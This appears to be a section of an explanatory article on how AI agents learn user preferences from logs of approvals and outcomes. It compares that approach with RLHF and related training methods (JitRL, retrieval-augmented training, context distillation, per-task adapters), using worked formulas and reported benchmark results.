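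Separate estimates for two people don't settle a conflict over something they both use. If they disagree about the length of a summary, the agent can follow whoever asked for it. But a bad push to the main branch affects the whole team, so one person's approval shouldn't cancel another's restriction. The agent should push only if the owner of the work and the branch's maintainer both allow it. A cautious user can then block pushes of their own work, and the maintainer can block pushes to the branch, but neither can decide for everyone else.

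The newest verdict shouldn't automatically override earlier ones either. When one person changes an instruction, the later version usually replaces the earlier one, but a conflicting verdict from someone else doesn't mean the first person has changed their mind. Decision Context, as described earlier, treats these cases differently.

Sometimes the agent should apply no learned preference. MPT includes requests for which the history supports no relevant preference, and an agent loses points if it fills in a value anyway. An agent should also abstain when two people's rules conflict and neither has the authority to decide. An agent that abstains can leave the class open in a flight search and show every fare, but it should ask before pushing code.

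Models seem unlikely to ask for clarification without prompting. Dabas and colleagues let seven models reply freely in 21 of their scenarios instead of requiring a tool call. Six asked for clarification in 1% to 11% of their responses, and Kimi K2.5 did so in 32%. A program may therefore have to detect the conflict or missing evidence and stop the agent.

### Broad preferences or narrow rules?

Broad inference could save users from correcting the same thing in every new setting. Someone who has made thrifty choices with three tools, for example, shouldn't have to explain that preference again for a fourth. PREFINE nearly doubled the score on values that had never appeared, from 17.5 to 32.3. It also kept its lead on seven tools that the researchers introduced only after the hypotheses had been written. But nobody measured how many corrections this would save a real user, and at 32.3 the agent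 still got most of these values wrong.

The case for narrow rules is that applying a preference wrongly can do serious harm, and MemDrift shows that a few remarks about private life can cause such errors. But MemDrift's rates come from scenarios designed to produce errors, and PREFINE's come from histories built to contain a consistent preference, so neither paper shows how often a broad preference would help or harm in ordinary use.

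The same choice can be right in one benchmark and wrong in the other. In MPT, economy is the right class for a thrifty user who books a flight. In Dabas and colleagues' scan instructions, an agent fails if it books economy for a chief executive because the user likes to save money. The inference about the user is equally sound in both cases, but the user's thrift is irrelevant to the second flight because it is for someone else.

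A broad preference works best when the right value depends on the user's taste and the user bears the consequences. When the task or a company's policy determines the right value, the agent should ignore the user's habits. It also matters whether the user would notice a mistake. A traveller who sees "economy" on the booking page can change it, which adds a correction to the log. If the agent reduces a data check, the user sees nothing wrong until bad data causes a problem.

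The agent can begin with a narrow rule and widen it when evidence comes from different kinds of situation. PREFINE's check applies a similar standard. It accepted the broad preference for budget-friendly options because the user's choices in several sessions supported it. Two denied pushes to the same branch support little more than a rule about that branch. If the developer later stops the agent from emailing an unreviewed draft to a client and from posting unfinished notes on the team's website, a broader preference against sharing unreviewed work becomes plausible. The agent could then ask the developer to confirm that preference and say which projects it covers before relying on it.

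## How does this differ from fine-tuning on human feedback?

The developer's agent avoids the main branch because a program keeps adding the rule to its context. A company that trains language models could produce a similar tendency without any memory by asking many people which of two proposed actions is better, then changing the model's weights to favour the kind of action they chose. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

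### From comparisons to new weights

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, divides the method into three steps.

The first step teaches the model to answer requests, because a model that has only learned to continue text is a poor assistant. When Lambert gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then drifted to senators, gambling law and the calendar. Training on examples of requests with good answers largely fixes this.

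In the second step, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer y to a prompt x a single score, r(x, y). It relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

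Only the difference between the scores matters. If one answer scores 2 and the other 1, the formula predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

A comparison adds 0.31 to the total if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower.

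In the third step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual objective, which is to maximise

average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_old)

Here π is the model during training and π_old is the model at the start of this step. The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Without a penalty, the model could drift towards answers that score well but aren't better, because the reward model only approximates what people want.

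The reward model's input includes the prompt and the answer but not who is asking. If 80 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting scores put A about 1.39 points ahead for everyone, including the 20 who preferred B. If most of the people in such a study liked pushes straight to main, our developer's two denials would make almost no difference to the trained model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a single score also can't represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

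Collecting the comparisons is also expensive. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) calls it a critical bottleneck, and Lambert mentions data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million that groups working in the open couldn't afford.

### The same formula without training

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and a program can apply that solution to a frozen model.

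Take one situation with a few possible actions. The advantage of an action, A(a), is how much better it does than the average in that situation. Replacing rewards with advantages subtracts the same number from every action, so it doesn't change which policy is best. The objective becomes

Σ π(a) A(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π_old(a))

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so we add the term λ(Σ π(a) − 1) and set the derivative for each action to zero:

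A(a) − β [log(π(a) / π_old(a)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for π(a) gives

π_new(a) = π_old(a) × exp(A(a)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is therefore the old one, with each probability multiplied by exp(A/β) and the results rescaled.

A language model first gives every option an output score, known as a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials. Multiplying a probability by exp(A/β) has the same effect as adding A/β to its score. RLHF changes the weights to bring the model closer to the best policy across many prompts. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, leave the weights alone and add the advantages to the scores while the agent is working. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.)

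Suppose that, with no log, the developer's agent pushes finished code to main 70% of the time and to a side branch 30% of the time. Suppose also that the developer has now approved a second push to a side branch. A program that scores an approval as 1 and a denial as 0 finds two zeros for main and two ones for side branches. The average is 0.5, so the advantages are −0.5 and +0.5. With β = 0.5:

| Action | Old probability | Multiplier | Product | New probability |
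|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push to main | 0.70 | exp(−1) = 0.368 | 0.258 | 24% |
| Push to a side branch | 0.30 | exp(1) = 2.718 | 0.815 | 76% |

A heavier penalty of β = 2 would leave main at 59%. A lighter penalty would bring it below 24% but never to zero, so an outright ban still needs a fixed rule. The arithmetic is exact, but the advantages in this example are based on only four clicks.

### Estimating advantages from a log

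Just-in-time reinforcement learning, or JitRL, learns from how well runs went, not from approvals. After each run, a language model gives every action a score from −3 to +3, depending on how useful it was and how certain the scoring model is. The program then calculates a return for each action that includes what happened afterwards:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

On web tasks, γ is 0.1, so the next action's score counts for a tenth as much as the current one's. The memory stores the situation, the action and the return. The program replaces specific names and numbers in web addresses so that similar pages match, such as the pages for editing customer 123 and customer 456.

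At each new step, the model proposes three actions and the program retrieves up to ten records of similar situations. The average return across these records is the baseline. An action's advantage is the average return of the records in which the agent took that action, minus the baseline. The program also considers actions that appear in the records but that the model didn't propose. If an action has no record, the program occasionally gives it a bonus so that the agent tries it.

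In one example, the agent had to find customer reviews in a shop's administration pages. The model gave "Catalog" a score of 0.90 and "Marketing" 0.70, but this site keeps reviews under "Marketing". Past returns changed the scores to 0.40 and 1.40. If these were the only two options, the probability of clicking on "Catalog" would fall from 55% to 27%.

Li and colleagues also prove that the estimates approach the true advantages as the memory grows, though 40 records are far too few to come close to that limit. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in similar situations and that its behaviour changes more and more slowly.

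JitRL also departs from the formula by rescaling the advantages so that the largest has a size of about 1. In the developer's example, this would turn ±0.5 into ±1 and lower the probability of a push to main from 24% to 4%, and advantages of ±0.01 would give the same 4%. The rescaling keeps the calculation stable, but it discards the difference between a strong preference and a negligible one, and a single lucky record can have as much effect as a long history.

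The method needs access to the model's output scores, which many commercial models don't provide. For those models, JitRL prompts the model for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 for each action and converts the ratings into scores. The formula is then exact for those ratings, which may differ from the model's real probabilities.

There is no such formula for injected text, so nobody can calculate in advance how far the sentence "Push finished code to a side branch" will move the agent from 70%. To see how much this matters, Li and colleagues gave the agent the same retrieved records as text instead of adjusting its scores. On WebArena's shop-administration tasks, the success rate was 39.5% with no memory, 48.4% with the text and 52.3% with the adjusted scores. On its Reddit tasks, the figures were 39.6%, 54.6% and 57.6%. Plain text achieved most of the improvement that adjusting the scores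 did, and it works with any model.

### Results against trained agents

In the main tests, Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent attempted each WebArena task five times in a row and played each of three text adventure games from the Jericho collection 50 times.

| Agent | WebArena, all five attempts | WebArena, fifth attempt | Library, average score | Zork 1, average score | Zork 3, average score |
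|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 35.6% | 36.3% | 10.0 | 8.5 | 0.2 |
| Old transcripts in the context | 41.4% | 43.0% | 13.2 | 22.9 | 1.0 |
| Reflexion | 41.1% | 42.1% | 15.4 | 26.1 | 1.4 |
| EvoTest, which rewrites its own prompt | 39.2% | 42.5% | 21.5 | 46.8 | 2.6 |
| JitRL | 47.0% | 51.4% | 25.9 | 53.0 | 3.1 |

JitRL's gain on WebArena comes partly from repeating the same task. When the agent could retrieve only records of other tasks, JitRL still did best on all five sites, but its lead over the agent with no memory varied from 1.5 points on GitLab tasks to 18.6 on Reddit tasks.

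The paper also claims that JitRL outperforms fine-tuning. On 165 WebArena tasks, it reached 60.0%, compared with 46.1% for WebRL, an agent trained by reinforcement learning. But WebRL was running on Llama 3.1 70B, and JitRL's figure comes from its fifth attempt at each task. The appendix has fairer comparisons, in which both methods use the same model:

| Test | Model | JitRL | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
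| 165 web tasks, after learning on other tasks | Llama 3.1 70B | 40.9% | 46.1% (WebRL) |
| The same web tasks, learning during five attempts at each | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.0% | 27.3% (WebRL) |
| Library | Qwen3-32B | 20.8 | 13.6 (GRPO) |
| Zork 1 | Qwen3-32B | 42.1 | 16.2 (GRPO) |
| Zork 3 | Qwen3-32B | 2.3 | 1.1 (GRPO) |

Fine-tuning did better than JitRL when it had a large set of training tasks and plenty of time, but worse when both methods had to learn from a few attempts. GRPO, a common training algorithm, nearly matched JitRL on Zork 1 after the researchers searched for better settings, with an average score of 40.7, but it needed 3,200 games, compared with 50 for JitRL.

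WebRL costs far more than JitRL. Li and colleagues estimate that training WebRL takes 154 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors and costs about $9,900. JitRL cost $200 in the test where WebRL outperformed it and $290 in the main WebArena test, where the agent with no memory cost $200.

However, a company pays for training once, while the extra cost of memory recurs. If a trained agent costs as much to run as one with no memory, memory's extra $90 per round of tests would total $9,900 after 110 rounds. A single developer may never use an agent that much, but a company serving thousands of customers with the same needs could do so quickly.

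Neither trained agent learned from human preferences. WebRL's reward came from a model that judged whether the task had succeeded, and GRPO's came from the game. The results therefore compare learning that updates the model's weights with learning that doesn't, but they do not measure how well either method captures what a user wants.

### How the two approaches compare

| | Memory of outcomes and approvals | Fine-tuning on human feedback |
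|---|---|---|
| Where the change is | In records or rules outside the model | In the weights |
| Whose judgements count | Those of the users whose records the program retrieves | Those of the people who compared answers, pooled into one score |
| Data needed | One clear correction can be enough | A large set of comparisons |
| Speed | From the next request | After a training run, which can take days or weeks |
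| Cost per use | Extra text to process, or a search at every step | No extra text once training is over |
| Inspection | Anyone can read the records, but only a test shows whether the agent follows them | Nobody can read a preference in the weights, so every check needs a test |
| Deletion | Delete the record and any copies | Go back to older weights or train again |
| Unfamiliar tasks | Depends on whether the memory holds something relevant | Can carry over widely, or fail outside the training tasks |

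Pooling judgements has advantages too. A reward model trained on thousands of comparisons is less sensitive to one careless click than a memory built from a single user's approvals. Training on pooled judgements can also teach an agent behaviour that no single user's log contains, such as how to refuse a dangerous request politely. Pooling works badly for the rule about the main branch, because other teams have good reasons to want the opposite.

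In practice, learning from logs differs most from fine-tuning in how easily a preference can be deleted. If a developer's rule applied only to a release, a program can delete it the next day. A company that had trained the same preference into a model would have to find out how widely the training had changed the model's behaviour before it could reverse the change.

### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

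*Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the last row of the table and then combined them. It used four small open models on ALFWorld's household tasks and on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments.

The retrieval system, ExpRAG, puts two complete past runs in the agent's context at the start of a task. The researchers fine-tuned the models to imitate a scripted expert's successful runs, which is supervised training, not RLHF. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. They trained the models only on the easier kinds of task, then tested each agent on both the easier and the harder kinds.

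The table shows success rates for Ministral 3-8B.

| Method | ALFWorld, familiar kinds | ALFWorld, new kinds | ScienceWorld, familiar kinds | ScienceWorld, new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 54.8% | 47.5% | 43.5% | 18.8% |
| Training only | 98.6% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 15.6% |
| Training, with retrieval added afterwards | 97.3% | 67.2% | 54.1% | 28.1% |
| Training with retrieved runs in the context | 97.3% | 88.5% | 58.8% | 42.2% |

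Training made the agent almost perfect on familiar kinds of household task, far ahead of the frozen model with retrieval, but the trained agent did worse than that model on new kinds. The other three models showed the same pattern on ALFWorld. One of them, Qwen 2.5-7B, scored 86.3% on familiar kinds and 21.3% on new ones.

The combined method trains the model on runs that already have retrieved examples in their context, so the model practises using examples as well as solving tasks. Models trained this way solved between 73.8% and 91.8% of the new household tasks in ALFWorld. The method was less reliable on ScienceWorld, where the smallest model, Gemma 3-4B, stayed at about 6% on new kinds of task with every method tried. Differences of a few points mean little with only 61 new tasks in ALFWorld and 64 in ScienceWorld, but most of the gains are much larger.

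The model had not been trained on these tasks, but its memory contained the expert's runs on the same kinds of task. Retrieval can only supply procedures that have been recorded, so the frozen Ministral model solved 11.5% of the new household tasks, instead of 48.1%, when its memory held only runs from the easier kinds.

Ferraz and colleagues also tried a memory that contained only the agent's own first attempt. On the new household tasks, all 61 of Ministral's first attempts had failed, yet the agent trained with retrieved runs did substantially better the second time. On ScienceWorld, the same kind of memory made the agent perform worse.

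Someone using a frozen commercial model can't use the combined method, because it changes the weights. But the method suggests that the company behind the model could train it to make good use of logs in general. That training wouldn't require any particular user's log, and each user's preferences could stay outside the weights.

### Moving hints into the weights

A long list of rules takes up space in every request and can distract the model. Once a rule has proved stable, a company can train the model to behave as though the rule were still in its context, a technique called context distillation.

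Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Memento No More*, applied it to an agent built on Llama 3.1 70B. They ran two copies of the model. The teacher reads the task and a set of hints written by a person, while the student reads the same task, usually without the hints. Training changes the student's weights to reduce

KL(π_teacher(a | s, h) ‖ π_student(a | s))

where s is the task and everything the agent has done so far, h is the hints, and a is the next action. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every token, which contain more information than a single correct answer would.

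The first round of training covered descriptions of the tools and general advice. The researchers then watched the trained agent work, looked for recurring mistakes, and wrote a short hint for each. One hint was to remove duplicate institutions from a list. A language model searched the agent's runs for the steps where each mistake occurred, and the teacher redid those steps with the hint. The student then trained on the teacher's corrected actions. Two rounds of correction used 36 hints for ToolQA, a set of questions that require database lookups, and 24 for OfficeBench, a set of office tasks.

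| Agent | Hints in the context | ToolQA | OfficeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | All of them | 88.4% | 81.3% |
| Before training | Only those for the current kind of task | 96.9% | 89.1% |
| After round 1 | None | 91.8% | 82.8% |
| After round 2 | None | 95.7% | 87.3% |
| After round 3 | None | 97.9% | 90.3% |

The first two rows show how much irrelevant hints hurt. Selecting the right hints recovered nearly all of that loss without training, but the researchers chose them using each task's type, which a working agent would have to infer. The final agent read 7% to 10% as many input tokens as the agents with full prompts. On types of ToolQA question that it hadn't trained on, it scored 86.4%, compared with 74.7% for the untrained model with every hint. Its results on standard coding and mathematics tests didn't fall.

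Alakuijala and colleagues wrote the hints themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that rules compiled automatically from a log would work as well. The student also copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher doesn't follow a rule in its context, the student learns not to follow it either. If the rule came from a chance failure, training puts the mistake into the weights, where it is much harder to find.

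### A separate module for each kind of work

In *From History to State*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the original model frozen and train a separate LoRA adapter for each recurring kind of work. When the agent starts a shopping task, the program loads the shopping adapter. Each adapter takes up 0.5 to 0.7 gigabytes, and training a new one does not change the others.

The adapter holds the general procedure, but the agent also needs a record of its progress in the current task. An ordinary program keeps this record and summarises it briefly before every action, for example by listing which product options the agent has selected and which remain. The agent receives the request, this summary, the current page and its last step, but not the rest of the history.

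The adapter first learns to imitate successful runs. It then practises in the environment, with rewards for progress and penalties for invalid or repeated actions. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Qwen3-8B completed 23.6% of tasks with the summary but no training. Imitation raised this to 62.2%, and practice then raised it to 76.8%. The trained agent used 488 prompt tokens per step on WebShop, compared with 3,093 for an untrained agent that read its full history. This comparison doesn't include the compute used for training.

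The full-history agent completed only 3.8% of the WebShop tasks and had no memory of earlier runs. The experiment therefore shows that an adapter can replace a long prompt, but not that it outperforms a good memory system.

Separate adapters are not clearly better than one. A single adapter for all of ALFWorld's household tasks reached 86.4% on familiar tasks and 88.1% on unseen ones, compared with 83.6% and 89.6% for separate adapters. The stronger reason to keep them separate is that a company can remove or replace the adapter for one kind of work without affecting the rest, although it still can't remove a single lesson from an adapter.

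Xie and colleagues would have to train a new adapter for each new kind of work, because existing ones don't carry over. Training one requires successful runs to imitate, a program to track progress, and a safe place to practise. When a language model wrote the tracking program and reward rules for WebShop, the final success rate was 65.8% instead of 76.8%.

For the developer's agent, committing code in the house style might eventually justify training an adapter, because the procedure is stable and the agent can practise on a copy of the project. The rule about main has neither property. It rests on two denials, may expire, and takes up one line of text. The small classifiers described earlier, which learn from approvals while the model stays frozen, suit such cases better because each new verdict can update them immediately.

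### Why earlier training still matters

The shared formula multiplies everything the log contributes by the old probability, which comes from the weights. In the developer's example, the records reduced the odds of a push to main by a factor of about 7.4, which lowered the probability from 70% to 24%. If training had left the model with a 99% probability of pushing to main, the same records and β would lower it only to 93%. The agent would seem to have learned nothing, even though the records had reduced the odds by the same factor.

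JitRL also can't favour an action that is neither suggested by the model nor found in its records. For example, if opening a pull request instead of pushing appears in neither place, reweighting won't make the agent do it. An advantage of written rules is that they can specify such an action.

But a rule works only if the model tries to follow it, and models do that because an earlier stage of training rewarded them for following instructions. A base model like the one in Lambert's example might respond to "Push finished code to a side branch" by writing more of an imagined manual.

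Ferraz and colleagues found that a Ministral agent solved nearly twice as many new household tasks after training with retrieved runs as it did with its original weights, using the same memory and retrieval method in both cases. A log that seems useless with one model may therefore help another.

Training can also set limits that a log shouldn't be able to remove. A company may train its model to refuse certain requests, or to give the company's standing instructions priority over retrieved text. If a user's past approvals conflict with that training, the agent may ignore them, and in some cases the company will want it to. An observer can't tell from the agent's behaviour alone whether it ignored the approvals or failed to retrieve them.

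When a company replaces the model behind an agent, an adapter trained for the old weights generally won't work with the new ones and needs retraining. The log can be reused, but it may affect the new model differently. The new model might push to main less often even without the developer's rule about it, follow that rule more strictly, or apply it to branches the developer never mentioned.
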